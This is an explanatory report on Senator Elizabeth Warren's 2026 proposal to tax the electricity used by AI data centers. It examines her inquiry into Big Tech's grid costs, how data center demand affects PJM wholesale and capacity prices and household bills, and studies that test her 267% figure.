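# Elizabeth Warren's proposal to tax the electricity used by AI data centers

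## What Warren proposed in May 2026

On 27 May 2026 Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, called for a tax on the energy that data centers use. She made her case in an op-ed for *Time* magazine, "Why We Need to Tax AI", and *Warren for TIME* (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026) reprinted the full text the same day. A data center is a facility that mainly houses computers for processing, storing or transmitting data. Companies are building very large ones to train and run artificial intelligence, and residents in many places have begun to fight them, partly over electricity.

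Warren proposes the data center tax in a single paragraph near the end of her op-ed. She asks for "a reasonable excise tax on the energy used by data centers", so that families could recoup some of AI's gains while the country stays competitive. Most of the op-ed concerns jobs, health care and a tax code she considers rigged. Even so, when Roll Call reviewed AI tax ideas a month later in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), it put the data center tax ahead of her wealth tax and corporate minimum tax.

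An excise tax is a tax on a particular good or activity, such as gasoline or cigarettes. Warren's would apply to each unit of electricity a data center uses, so a company would owe it even in a year when it made no profit. Utilities bill electricity in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and one kWh is one kilowatt of power drawn for one hour. Engineers measure a data center's power demand in megawatts (MW), and one MW is 1,000 kilowatts. A 10 MW data center running at full power uses 10,000 kWh every hour, or about 88 million kWh a year.

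Warren wrote of taxing energy used, which is measured in kilowatt-hours. Broadband Breakfast, in *Elizabeth Warren* (2026), guessed that the tax would hit the largest data centers "on a per-kilowatt basis", which, taken literally, would be a charge on how much power a site draws at a given moment. The article also quotes an X post from two weeks earlier, in which Warren said a single AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households.

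In this debate, a hyperscaler is one of the few companies that run the largest fleets of data centers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta. A ratepayer is any customer who pays a utility for electricity, including Google, but politicians who promise to protect ratepayers mostly mean households.

### What she settled and what she left open

Warren wants to tax data centers' energy use, with larger data centers paying more. She writes that trillion-dollar companies control or operate most AI data centers, and that a well-designed tax would "focus on the companies that can afford it".

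Warren's phrase "the bigger the data center, the more they pay" could describe two quite different taxes. One is a flat tax per kilowatt-hour, under which a site that uses ten times the electricity owes ten times the tax. The other has a rate that rises with size, so a large site pays more for each kilowatt-hour than a small one.

Warren gave no rate beyond "reasonable", no threshold below which a small data center would owe nothing, and no bill text. She also did not define a data center. She uses "AI data centers" and "data centers" interchangeably, but companies' replies to an inquiry she had co-led the previous winter suggest that they are different. Google (2026) told her that the main uses of a given data center, AI or otherwise, change over time. Equinix, which rents out space and power in its buildings to more than 10,000 customers, wrote that none of its data centers hosts AI alone,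 and that its customers include hospitals and 911 call centers. Taxing only AI data centers would therefore require some way to separate the electricity used for AI from the rest of a building's use, while taxing all data centers would avoid that problem but also tax the electricity used to serve hospitals and 911 call centers.

The size of a site is also a poor guide to the wealth of the company using it. Equinix told the senators that its shared facilities in the US average about 10 MW, with none above 35 MW, while a site it builds for one or a few cloud companies may supply them with hundreds. CoreWeave, an AI-focused cloud company, reported 41 data centers with about 590 MW of active power in total, an average of about 14 MW. If Congress exempted every site under 50 MW (an invented figure, since Warren offers none), much of CoreWeave might escape a tax meant for AI, while a big hyperscaler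 site running email and search would pay. A test based on company size would cover the hyperscalers' small sites but could still miss CoreWeave, which told the senators it is not a "hyperscale technology conglomerate". Congress would also have to decide who sends in the payment, because for most of CoreWeave's capacity, the building's operator holds the agreement with the utility and CoreWeave is the operator's customer.

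The largest gap in the proposal is how the money would reach families. Independent Women (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the tax, correctly complained the following week that Warren had been unclear about this. "Recoup" could mean a check, a credit on the power bill or better public services, and Warren doesn't specify which she intends for this tax.

What she does give is a list of uses for AI tax revenue in general:

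- universal health care, so that a medical bill does not bankrupt people who lose their jobs to AI
- free education and apprenticeships
- a jobs guarantee
- stronger unemployment insurance

Most of these items are conditional, usually on AI eliminating jobs on a large scale or changing the nature of work. They also belong to her whole package, which includes a wealth tax and higher taxes on corporations and capital gains. She does not earmark the data center tax revenue for any of them, and none is specifically for households whose power bills have risen.

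### The inquiry behind the proposal

Warren had been pressing technology companies about electricity for months before the op-ed. In December 2025, she and two other Democratic senators, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, wrote to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, CoreWeave, and the data center operators Equinix and Digital Realty, which house other firms' computers. They sent the letters on Monday, December 15, according to a news report that Warren's office reposted as *Senators Investigate Role of A.I. Data Centers in Rising Electricity Costs* (2025), and announced the investigation the next day.

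*Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers' Role* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, sets out the senators' complaint that utilities spend billions on power plants and transmission lines to serve data centers, then pass the cost on to all their customers through higher rates. The senators cited Indiana Michigan Power, which expects to spend $17 billion over several years on plants to meet data center demand in its region. Contracts between data centers and utilities are almost always confidential, so outsiders cannot see how they split these costs. The senators wanted data centers to pay a greater share upfront and gave the companies until 12 January 2026 to answer.

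All seven replied between 12 and 16 January. Google committed to paying for all the electricity it uses and to "contributing to other costs associated with growth". Later in the letter it went further, saying that it works with utilities and regulators to cover the cost of new infrastructure "directly attributable" to its growth. Microsoft wrote that it pays for its electricity and for the infrastructure that generates and delivers it. Amazon and Meta said they already pay their full costs. Digital Realty described the minimum charges and long contracts that utilities impose on large customers, but made no pledge of its own.

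Microsoft and Equinix also supported separate rate classes, under which a utility puts its very large customers in a category with its own prices. Meta was more guarded. It backed special terms for large users, but wanted regulators to set a customer's costs by how it uses energy and not by what business it is in. (A tax on data centers alone would go by the business, so Meta's position here gives some idea of how it might receive one.)

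Google, Amazon, Meta and Equinix also disputed the senators' premise. They cited work from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, to argue that big new customers can hold rates down by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more electricity sold. CoreWeave did not join them and called the concern about shifting costs onto consumers "legitimate and important".

Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published the companies' replies and a list of the senators' objections on 22 January in *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026). The senators objected that the companies had not explained how they would cover the full cost of grid upgrades or disclosed the rates they pay. They also argued that a separate rate class, with no other safeguard, would not protect residents if a company abandoned a data center after the utility had built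 for it. Axios, in *Dems skeptical of Big Tech data center promises* (2026), reported the same doubts and Van Hollen's plan to push a bill requiring data centers to cover the costs of the energy they need.

The replies are somewhat better than the senators suggested. The senators quoted Google's vaguer sentence and left out both Google's and Microsoft's statements on infrastructure. But they also credited CoreWeave with supporting separate rate classes, when it wrote only about allocating costs to whoever causes them. Some companies already sign contracts that cover what happens if they walk away. Amazon reported accepting minimum charges, financial guarantees and terms of ten years or more, and Equinix described "take-or-pay" agreements, under which it owes the money even if a project never materializes.

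On prices, though, the senators have a much stronger case. Google confirmed that it keeps its pricing terms confidential, subject to review by regulators, and CoreWeave gave a similar answer. Outsiders can't check a pledge to pay "full cost" if they can see neither the cost nor the payment. The phrase "directly attributable" in Google's letter covers a substation that a utility builds for one campus, but it is much less clear that it covers a cost that many customers cause together.

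Warren then sought the missing data with Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri. In March 2026 they asked the Energy Information Administration, the federal agency for energy statistics, about its plans to survey data centers. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), policymakers, utilities and local communities were "operating in the dark" without such figures. In April Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) announced that the agency planned its first mandatory survey of data centers and their energy use. The government would need much the same information to tax that energy use.

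In the inquiry, Warren asked data centers to pay for the costs they cause. The tax would collect money on top of what they pay the utility, even from a site that had covered all its costs. Warren seems aware of the difference. In the op-ed, she first names rising utility bills as one problem for policymakers to tackle, then turns to taxing AI as a way to share its gains. She does not promise that the tax would lower anyone's power bill.

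### No bill so far

Warren sits on the Senate Finance Committee (Bloomberg Tax, *Elizabeth Warren Demands AI Legislation Include Tax*, 2026), which handles tax legislation, but news coverage up to early December 2026 shows no bill from her for a data center energy tax. By contrast, she reintroduced her wealth tax bill in March. On data centers, she has limited her work to oversight. In September she joined other Senate Democrats in questioning four technology companies about their tax breaks (Almazora, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, 2026). In October she co-wrote a Senate report arguing that big technology firms mislead the public about the costs and benefits of data centers (Popli, *Senate Investigation Challenges Big Tech's Case for AI Data Centers*, 2026).

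Other senators have since taken up the subject. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released proposals on 23 October on wage security and contributions from data centers, published on the committee's website as *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25, with Warren opposed, to take up the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a broad bill to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. One provision would make AI companies and data center developers pay for the power and grid improvements that their facilities need.

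The vote is weak evidence of Warren's views on the provision, though it looks odd after she had spent a year demanding roughly this. Greenwood (2026), in *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*, reports no reason for her vote, and the objections other opponents gave concerned the rest of the bill. Jeff Merkley of Oregon supported making data centers pay their share, but objected that the package would encourage fossil fuels and weaken environmental protections. Van Hollen, Warren's partner in the inquiry, also voted no, over an offshore wind project and protections for the Chesapeake Bay.

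### The argument in five premises

Warren's case for the tax consists of five claims, though she doesn't set them out step by step and leaves one of them implicit.

1. **Data centers raise household electricity costs.** Warren writes that they are "jacking up utility bills", and cites increases of as much as 267% over five years for families living near large ones.
2. **A tax on energy use reaches AI's biggest winners.** She wants the tax to "scale with AI's impact", so electricity has to be a fair stand-in for how much a company gains from AI. Her support for this is that trillion-dollar companies control or operate most AI data centers.
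3. **Those companies would bear the tax.** This is the unstated one. She writes of companies that can afford to pay, which is a separate matter from whether they would end up poorer or would recover the money from customers, workers or suppliers.
4. **The money would let families recoup some of the gains.** For that to happen the tax has to raise a sum worth having, and Congress has to spend it on families.
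5. **The US would stay competitive.** Warren asserts this in half a sentence. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who co-chairs the Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus, holds the opposite view. He told Roll Call that if the country taxes AI, development will slow down or go elsewhere, and he named China.

The claim that data centers raise household electricity bills has drawn the most public anger, and Warren and her colleagues based their entire 2025 inquiry on it. Warren also argues that the public is owed a share because companies trained AI on human creativity, federal money paid for part of the underlying research, and the data centers use American land and a shared grid. That argument could support the tax without the claim about bills, but it would justify a tax on AI profits or on shares in AI companies equally well. The harm to ratepayers is the reason electricity seems like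 the natural thing to tax.

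## How data center demand reaches household power bills

A household's power bill pays for generating electricity, carrying it long distances on high-voltage lines (transmission), and delivering it through local poles and wires (distribution). The bill also includes taxes and fees. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, puts the average split at 58% for generation, 13% for transmission and 29% for distribution, though the shares vary by utility. In much of the country, the generation part covers both the electricity itself (energy) and payments to power plants for being available when demand peaks (capacity).

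The Energy Information Administration's *Factors affecting electricity prices* gives an average household price of 17.30 cents per kWh in 2025. Industrial customers paid 8.62 cents, mainly because they can take power at high voltage and need less of the local network. At the household price, a home using 10,000 kWh a year would have paid $1,730, of which roughly $1,000 would have gone to generation, based on the association's breakdown of the price.

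A large data center also connects at high voltage, often through its own substation, so it has little effect on the distribution part of a household's bill. It can change the bill mainly through energy, capacity and transmission. Distribution costs have been rising anyway. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and The Brattle Group (2026) found that investor-owned utilities spent more on distribution and transmission between 2019 and 2024, after inflation, partly because of aging equipment, while their generation costs fell.

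### Wholesale energy

The wholesale price is what generators charge utilities and other suppliers, while households pay the retail price. In regions with organized power markets, a grid operator collects offers from power plants, runs the cheapest first and keeps adding plants until supply matches demand. Every plant it runs receives the price offered by the last one added.

In an invented example, existing customers in a small market use 1,000 MW, and the last plant running charges $40 per megawatt-hour (MWh, or 1,000 kWh). A 50 MW data center opens, and the grid operator has to start a plant that charges $60 per MWh. The data center pays $3,000 an hour for its power. The existing customers' cost rises from $40,000 an hour to $60,000, and the extra $20,000 goes to the owners of plants that were already running.

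A data center can pay for everything it uses and still make power more expensive for everyone else. Amazon and Meta told Warren that they already pay their full costs, which may be true of their own bills but doesn't show whether they raise other customers' bills.

The effect is usually smaller than in the example. In many hours, the next plant in line costs about the same to run as the last one, so an extra 50 MW hardly moves the price. The price rises most on hot afternoons and cold mornings, when the cheaper plants are all running already. Over several years, high prices should attract new plants, which would bring the price back down.

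A cluster of data centers can raise wholesale power prices nearby by far more than it raises the regional average. PJM Interconnection (PJM) runs the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington DC, an area with more than 67 million people (PJM, 2026). It calculates a nodal price, which is the wholesale price at one point on the grid. This price combines the cost of energy across the whole system, the cost of congestion and the cost of power lost along the wires. When the lines into an area are full, PJM has to run a more expensive plant inside that area, and the congestion component pushes the local price above the price elsewhere.

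However, a family living beside the cluster does not pay the nodal price. Most consumers pay a rate based on the average cost of power over a season, according to EIA, and a utility usually charges the same rate across a wide territory. The family's bill also includes costs other than wholesale energy. If energy made up a hypothetical 40% of the bill, doubling the wholesale price would add at most 40% to it, and doubling the price at a single node would add much less.

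Wholesale energy in PJM cost $72.68 per MWh in the first half of 2026, up 47.7% from a year earlier, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. Total electricity use rose only 2.5%. The monthly figures suggest that data centers were not the main cause of the increase. Energy averaged $155 per MWh in January and then between $40 and $48 from March through June. Data centers run all year, so winter weather seems a much more likely cause of a one-month spike that large. Data centers probably made the spike worse, though, because their constant demand leaves fewer spare plants for a cold snap.

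Nobody has published a comparable dollar figure for data centers' share of that energy cost. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told the trade publication Utility Dive that data centers have raised energy and transmission costs too, but his company's published estimates cover only capacity costs.

### Capacity

A capacity market is an auction that pays power plants to be available in future. PJM held its latest auction in July 2026 for the 2028/29 delivery year (June 2028 through May 2029). Most figures in the steps below come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

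1. PJM forecasts the highest demand of the delivery year. This forecast included 21,470 MW of data centers, some of them operating and others only expected.
2. It adds a reserve large enough that supply should fall short only once in ten years. The target came to 156,013 MW. PJM counts a plant by what it is likely to deliver when the system is under most strain, which is less than its maximum output.
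3. Plant owners offer their capacity at a price, and so do customers willing to cut their use when PJM asks. Offers came to 139,595 MW. Some utilities supply their own capacity outside the auction, and they added 10,864 MW.
4. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, up to a demand curve that makes it pay more when capacity is scarce. Every seller whose offer it accepts gets the same price. Supply fell 6,831 MW short of the target this time, and the price hit a cap of $325 per MW per day.
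5. During the delivery year, PJM charges the cost to the companies that supply customers, and they recover it through their rates. NRG (2025), a power supplier, explains that a business customer's capacity cost is the local price multiplied by its contribution to peak demand.

PJM accepted offers for 138,318 MW. At $325 a day for 365 days, that comes to $16.4 billion. For 2024/25, the price had been $28.92 and the total $2.2 billion. The four auctions since then, with Monitoring Analytics' count of the data center demand in each forecast, went as follows:

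| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Total | Data centers in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 7,927 MW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (capped) | $16.1 billion | 11,993 MW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (capped) | $16.4 billion | 17,071 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (capped) | $16.4 billion | 21,470 MW |

Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion (38.2%) of the latest auction's total to data centers, and $29.4 billion (46.2%) of the total for all four auctions. The dollar figures are the difference between what the auctions cost and what they would have cost with no data centers in the forecast.

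That difference is larger than the amount other customers lose, because data centers pay for capacity too. PJM's target implies a forecast peak of about 166,000 MW, of which data centers make up roughly 13%. If all of them open and pay in proportion, they will cover about $2.1 billion of the $16.4 billion. Everyone else will then pay about $4.2 billion more than they would have without data centers. That is still a lot of money, but it is a third less than the headline figure. If many of the expected data centers never open, the cost to other customers moves back toward $6.3 billion. (The calculation also ignores customers whose suppliers own plants or hold long-term contracts, and who, as PJM points out, don't pay the auction price.)

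Some of this cost is already in current bills. Utility Dive (2026) reported the monitor's estimate that data centers added $10.48 per MWh, or 9% of the wholesale cost of power, through the capacity market from January through July 2026. That is about one cent per kWh, or $105 a year for a home using 10,000 kWh if its supplier passes on the average cost. For the same annual total, households tend to use more power at peak times than factories or data centers do, so their share may well be higher.

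The cap has also hidden part of the effect. PJM agreed to it with the governors of its states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets. Monitoring Analytics estimated that the 2027/28 auction would have cost another $9.9 billion without the cap, Utility Dive reported.

High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but so far they have attracted very few. New plants and upgrades to existing ones made up 525 MW of the capacity PJM bought in July. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) blame slow permitting, equipment shortages and the market's design in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. PJM guarantees a price for only one year, which does little to reassure investors in plants that have to run for decades, particularly while PJM is considering rewriting the rules. Meanwhile, most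 of the extra money goes to existing plants.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) criticize PJM more harshly in *Full of Cold Air*, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells grid and data center forecasts. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They mainly blame the auction's design and modeling. Their findings and the monitor's conflict less than they seem to, because when supply is tight, either removing the data centers or correcting the model would lower the price, so the savings can overlap. Monitoring Analytics also says that data centers did not cause the whole increase in capacity costs. But its estimate takes PJM's rules as given, and better rules might have made the same data centers cheaper to accommodate.

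The forecast is another weak point, since PJM buys capacity for data centers that nobody has built yet. After the July auction, PJM planned a "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 MW to fill the gap. FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM postponed it (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). The Joint Consumer Advocates had already objected to charging suppliers that serve no data centers, saying this was not "rational or fair".

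By November, utilities had cut their forecasts for large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink to 630 MW, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. A cut that deep, made before the July auction, would have closed most of the auction's shortfall. Supply would still have been tight, so the price might have stayed at the cap. Customers will pay the July price in 2028/29, even though utilities revised the forecast behind it within four months.

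PJM planned its next capacity auction for December 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that state consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to wait until it had taken data centers out of the forecast, and warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions. A data center's demand raises the price for everyone who buys in the same auction, and Monitoring Analytics wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate one. Google, Meta, Microsoft and others pledged at the White House in March to protect consumers from the cost of their power needs, but Bowring told Utility Dive that they cannot keep the pledge under PJM's current rules.

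### New lines and substations

Utilities recover the cost of the grid through rates that regulators approve. In a rate case, a utility adds up its annual costs, including operating expenses, depreciation on its equipment, and a return for its investors. The state commission then divides the total among customer classes, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users. It can assign the cost of some equipment directly to the customer who uses it. It splits the cost of shared equipment by a formula, usually based on each class's share of peak demand, total electricity use, or the number of customers.

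Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a data center needs its own $50 million substation and also forces the utility to build a $150 million line elsewhere on the network. The utility recovers a tenth of the cost each year, so it needs $5 million a year for the substation and $15 million for the line. The commission charges the data center for the substation. It treats the line as shared and splits the cost by peak demand, of which households account for 45% and the data center for 10%. Households then pay $6.75 million a year toward the line, and the data center pays $1.5 million.

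Commissions spread the cost of a new line among customers because power flows over the whole network, the line usually makes service more reliable for other people, and it is often hard to say which customer's growth made it necessary. Google's promise to cover "directly attributable" infrastructure may therefore not include the line in the example.

The choice of formula also affects how much each class of customer pays. A data center draws power at a nearly constant rate day and night, while household demand rises sharply on hot evenings, so the data center's share of total kWh is larger than its share of the peak. A commission that splits the cost of a line by peak demand will charge households more, and the data center less, than one that splits it by kWh. Neither formula is obviously wrong, and the peak formula reflects how engineers size a line.

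Timing is another risk, because the utility may have to start recovering the cost of a line as soon as it is in service, while the data center takes years to reach full power. If the company cancels or leaves, the remaining customers pay for the line. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents the state's utility customers, told PJM that heavy losses in the data center industry would leave existing "captive customers" at risk of these stranded costs. It also warned that PJM's forecasts of data center growth would lead to transmission projects for customers across the region. FERC oversees the rates for large interstate lines, and a grid operator may divide the cost among many utilities, so a household can pay for a line that serves data centers in another state. Large-load tariffs are meant to limit these risks by making very big customers cover the costs they cause.

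So far, transmission has added much less to PJM's costs than energy or capacity. It cost $19.88 per MWh in the first half of 2026, 5.6% more than a year earlier, while the cost of capacity tripled. But lines take years to plan and build, and customers pay for them over decades, so the current figure is a poor guide to what today's data centers will eventually cost them.

### When a data center lowers bills

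Google, Amazon, Meta and Equinix told the senators that large new customers can hold rates down. They can, if the utility doesn't need much new equipment to serve them. Much of a utility's spending is fixed, because it owes the same amount for its existing lines and plants however much power it sells. Selling more power spreads those fixed costs over more kWh, so each kWh can cost less.

A hypothetical utility sells 10 billion kWh a year. Its fixed costs are $800 million a year, or 8 cents per kWh, and energy costs another 4 cents. All customers pay the same rate of 12 cents per kWh, so a household using 10,000 kWh a year pays $1,200. A new data center will use 1 billion kWh a year, a constant load of about 114 MW.

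If the grid has spare room, the utility needs only minor equipment, which adds $10 million a year to its costs. If the grid is full, the utility has to build a power plant and a power line, which add $150 million a year. It also runs more expensive plants, which raises the energy cost to 4.2 cents.

| Invented case | Fixed costs | Power sold | Energy cost per kWh | Rate per kWh | Household's yearly bill |
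|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $800 million | 10 billion kWh | 4.0¢ | 12.0¢ | $1,200 |
| Spare room on the grid | $810 million | 11 billion kWh | 4.0¢ | 11.4¢ | $1,136 |
| Full grid | $950 million | 11 billion kWh | 4.2¢ | 12.8¢ | $1,284 |
| Full grid, and the data center later closes | $950 million | 10 billion kWh | 4.0¢ | 13.5¢ | $1,350 |

The same data center lowers the household's annual power bill by $64 in one place and raises it by $84 in the other. If the data center closes after the utility has built everything needed to serve it, the household pays $150 more than it did at the start.

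At 12 cents, the data center pays $120 million a year, of which $40 million covers its energy and $80 million goes toward fixed costs. Other customers pay less as long as serving it adds less than $80 million a year in new fixed costs and energy prices don't change. Industrial customers pay about half the household price on average. If this data center got a discount and paid 8 cents, its contribution to fixed costs would fall to $40 million. The household would then save only $30 if the grid had spare room, and pay $132 more if the grid were full.

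Spare grid capacity also runs out, so the first data center in an area may lower bills and the fifth may raise them, even if the two are identical and pay the same rate. Most grids have plenty of spare capacity on a mild spring night and little on the hottest afternoon, so a data center that could cut its use during the few hours of highest demand each year would need much less new equipment. PJM is working on "connect and manage" rules that would let large customers join the grid on that condition. By PJM's figures, its region has no spare capacity left. Statistical studies of retail prices can test whether data centers have done more to raise bills or lower them in practice.

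### Who owns the power plants

How much data center demand raises household bills depends heavily on the state. In some states, including most of the Southeast, utilities own their power plants, and a commission sets rates to cover what those plants cost. Households there pay more if a data center's demand makes the utility burn costlier fuel or build something new, but one expensive plant mostly does not raise the price they pay for power from the others, such as an old nuclear or coal plant.

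That effect reaches households much more directly in states that buy power in markets, such as New Jersey. Residents there choose a power supplier or take default service, for which the state oversees an auction among suppliers. Either way, the supplier buys energy and capacity at prices set in PJM's markets and recovers the cost from customers. Lahvis and colleagues write that the state's ratepayers are "directly and fully exposed" to the results of those markets. Average bills in New Jersey rose by roughly 17 to 20% in 2025, the year the ninefold jump in PJM's capacity price took effect, though Lahvis and colleagues attribute only part of the increase to capacity.

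A utility that owns its power plants protects households from price spikes but exposes them to its bad investments. In a market, a company that builds a plant for data centers that never come takes most of the loss. A utility in the same position can ask its commission to let it recover the money from customers. For-profit utilities also earn a return on what they build, which gives them a reason to believe optimistic forecasts. John Farrell of the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a group that favors local power generation, puts most of the blame for rising bills on these incentives. In *Are Data Centers to Blame for Rising Electricity Prices?* (2026), he argues that bills would keep climbing even if no new hyperscaler data centers were built.

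Indiana Michigan Power, whose building plan the senators had cited, has already faced this risk on a small scale. It and three sister companies supply their own capacity and stay out of PJM's main auctions. Early in 2026, they asked FERC for permission to sell up to 750 MW in a smaller PJM auction. According to Utility Dive, PJM's monitor and a generators' trade group said the companies appeared to have acquired the capacity for data centers that did not materialize. Capacity was scarce in PJM, so they had a good chance of finding a buyer. If supply had been plentiful, they might have had to sell at a loss and ask their customers to cover it.

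## How much data centers have raised household bills

Warren relies on a single figure as evidence that data centers raise household bills. In her op-ed, she wrote that electricity costs for families living near large data centers had "skyrocketed by as much as 267% over the past five years". Nine days later, she applied the same figure to people's "electricity bills" in a post on X. She and her colleagues had already used it in their December 2025 letters to technology companies, citing a Bloomberg article from that September.

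### Where the 267% comes from

Bloomberg's "AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring" (29 September 2025) examined wholesale nodal prices, covering tens of thousands of locations across the country, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). Futurism's *Power Play* adds that places within 50 miles of data centers were most affected by the increases. At some nodes near data centers, the price rose 267% between April 2020 and April 2025.

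So 267% is the top of the range, and prices in many other places rose much less. The increase also looks larger because it is measured from April 2020, when pandemic lockdowns had cut demand for electricity and natural gas was very cheap. The comparison reflects everything that changed in those five years, including the price of gas, so even the wholesale increase at those nodes is not all due to data centers.

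The writer Andy Masley has correctly objected that the figure is for wholesale nodal prices, not what residents pay. In *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, McCullough (2026) confirmed that the Bloomberg article was about wholesale prices and rated Warren's X post "Mostly False". Warren's office pointed PolitiFact to CBS News and Fortune, which had made the same mistake, and to reports of household bills in Virginia and Maryland that doubled or tripled last winter. Those bills were real, but they covered unusually cold months, when people use more power.

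Kenneth Gillingham, an economist at Yale, told PolitiFact that wholesale prices affect only the supply part of a bill, which makes up about 30% to 50% of the total. Suppose a family pays $100 a month, $40 of it for supply, and the wholesale price rises 267% at only one node.

- If the family's utility bought all its power at that node, the $40 would become $146.80 and the bill would come to $206.80, an increase of 107%.
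- If the utility bought 5% of its power there, only $2 of the $40 would be affected. The $2 would become $7.34 and the bill would come to $105.34, an increase of about 5%.

The second case is much closer to how utilities work.

### What happened to actual bills

The average residential electricity price still rose 42% in five years, according to federal data that McCullough looked up in June 2026. Between March 2021 and March 2026, it rose 94% in Washington DC, 74% in Maryland, 73% in Maine and 58% in New York. Washington's increase, the largest of these, is about a third of Warren's figure.

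These figures are not adjusted for inflation, which was high for much of the period. Residential electricity prices rose roughly in line with inflation from 2019 through 2024, according to Latitude Media's *Studies say data centers don't raise rates*. In 2025 they rose 6%, more than twice the rate of inflation.

Electricity prices have not consistently risen faster in states with more data centers. Virginia has more of them than any other state, but its residential price rose 28.1% between 2020 and 2025, compared with about 35% nationally, according to Masley's *Data centers & electricity*. Prices rose faster in Maine, which has hardly any data centers, than in almost any other state. Masley concludes that data centers had not affected the average American's bill as of 2025, but accepts that they have raised costs in particular places.

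Masley himself raises one problem with comparing states like this. Companies look for places with cheap power and spare grid capacity, where a new data center raises prices the least. Virginia's prices might have risen even less without its data centers.

Costs also cross state lines. Maryland and Washington, D.C., share PJM's grid with northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers. Virginia's largest utility owns many of the power plants that supply it, while Maryland's suppliers mostly buy power at market prices, so a Virginia data center may well raise bills more in Baltimore than in Richmond. Officials in both Maryland and Washington have named data centers as one cause of rising bills.

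### Studies of retail prices

Companies most often cite research by Berkeley Lab, some of it done with The Brattle Group. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues) found that states where electricity use grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. In the states where use grew fastest, average prices fell after adjusting for inflation. The lab's spring 2026 data edition led to the same conclusion, and the July edition, *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (LBNL, 2026), covers prices through 2025.

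This supports the companies less than it seems to. The average covers factories and offices as well as homes, and the relationship shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers looked at residential prices alone. It also reflects all growth in electricity use, not just growth from data centers. Independent Women used a similar comparison against Warren. Prices rose by an average of 58% in the five states where electricity sales fell most from 2015 to 2025, and by 13% in the states where sales grew most. But high prices also cause sales to fall, as factories leave and homeowners install solar panels, so this kind of comparison can't show whether the price increases or the drop in sales came first.

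*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to isolate data centers' effect on electricity prices. Latitude Media notes that utilities own EPRI, the research group where Watten and Blanford work. The study uses prices in 48 states from 2015 to 2024. Because companies choose where to build, the researchers needed something that had drawn data centers to some states but had no other connection with the price of power. They used the 1947 plan for the interstate highways, because fiber-optic cable tends to follow the highways and data centers tend to follow the cable.

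They first used the miles of planned highway in each state to predict its data center capacity. Then they tested whether states with more predicted capacity had higher residential prices, after accounting for population, economic output and region. They estimate that doubling data center capacity lowered the residential price by 3.5%, with a plausible range from 1.4% to 12.1%. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the effect was half as large. (The 3.5% is slightly too big even on their own numbers. They measure capacity on a logarithmic scale, on which a doubling works out to about 2.4%.)

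Their most quoted result is that data centers cut the average customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024. They calculated this by applying their estimate for the whole decade to the growth in those later years. Their estimate for those years alone would give roughly 3%.

Their evidence against a large increase is more convincing than their evidence for a decrease. The highway plan never changes, so they could use it only to compare states with each other, and any lasting difference between states that their controls miss would look like an effect of data centers. When they instead compared each state with its own past, the effect was close to zero. Costs that cross state lines are also a problem. If Virginia's data centers raise prices in Maryland, Virginia looks cheap by comparison, and the difference looks like a saving from its data centers. The researchers tested for effects on neighboring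 states, but the highway plan was too weak a predictor there to give a conclusive result.

Other researchers have found increases. In *Who Pays for Growth?*, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) linked the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to the prices and investments of the utilities that serve them. Residential rates rose after data centers arrived, but they rose less where the utility made better use of its existing equipment, which fits the companies' argument about spare capacity. Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech studied counties where data centers opened. They found the clearest increases where the utility serves few other counties, so averaging across its service area hides less of a local effect.

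Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California studied how data centers affect electricity prices, from single grid nodes to household bills. Hiatt summarized the results in *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief for the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that blames rising rates partly on wind and solar power. At nodes in California, a new data center raised congestion costs by $1.45 to $2.30 per MWh. Across wider pricing zones in four other markets, the wholesale price rose by $3.44 per MWh in the following year. The effect on household bills was very small.

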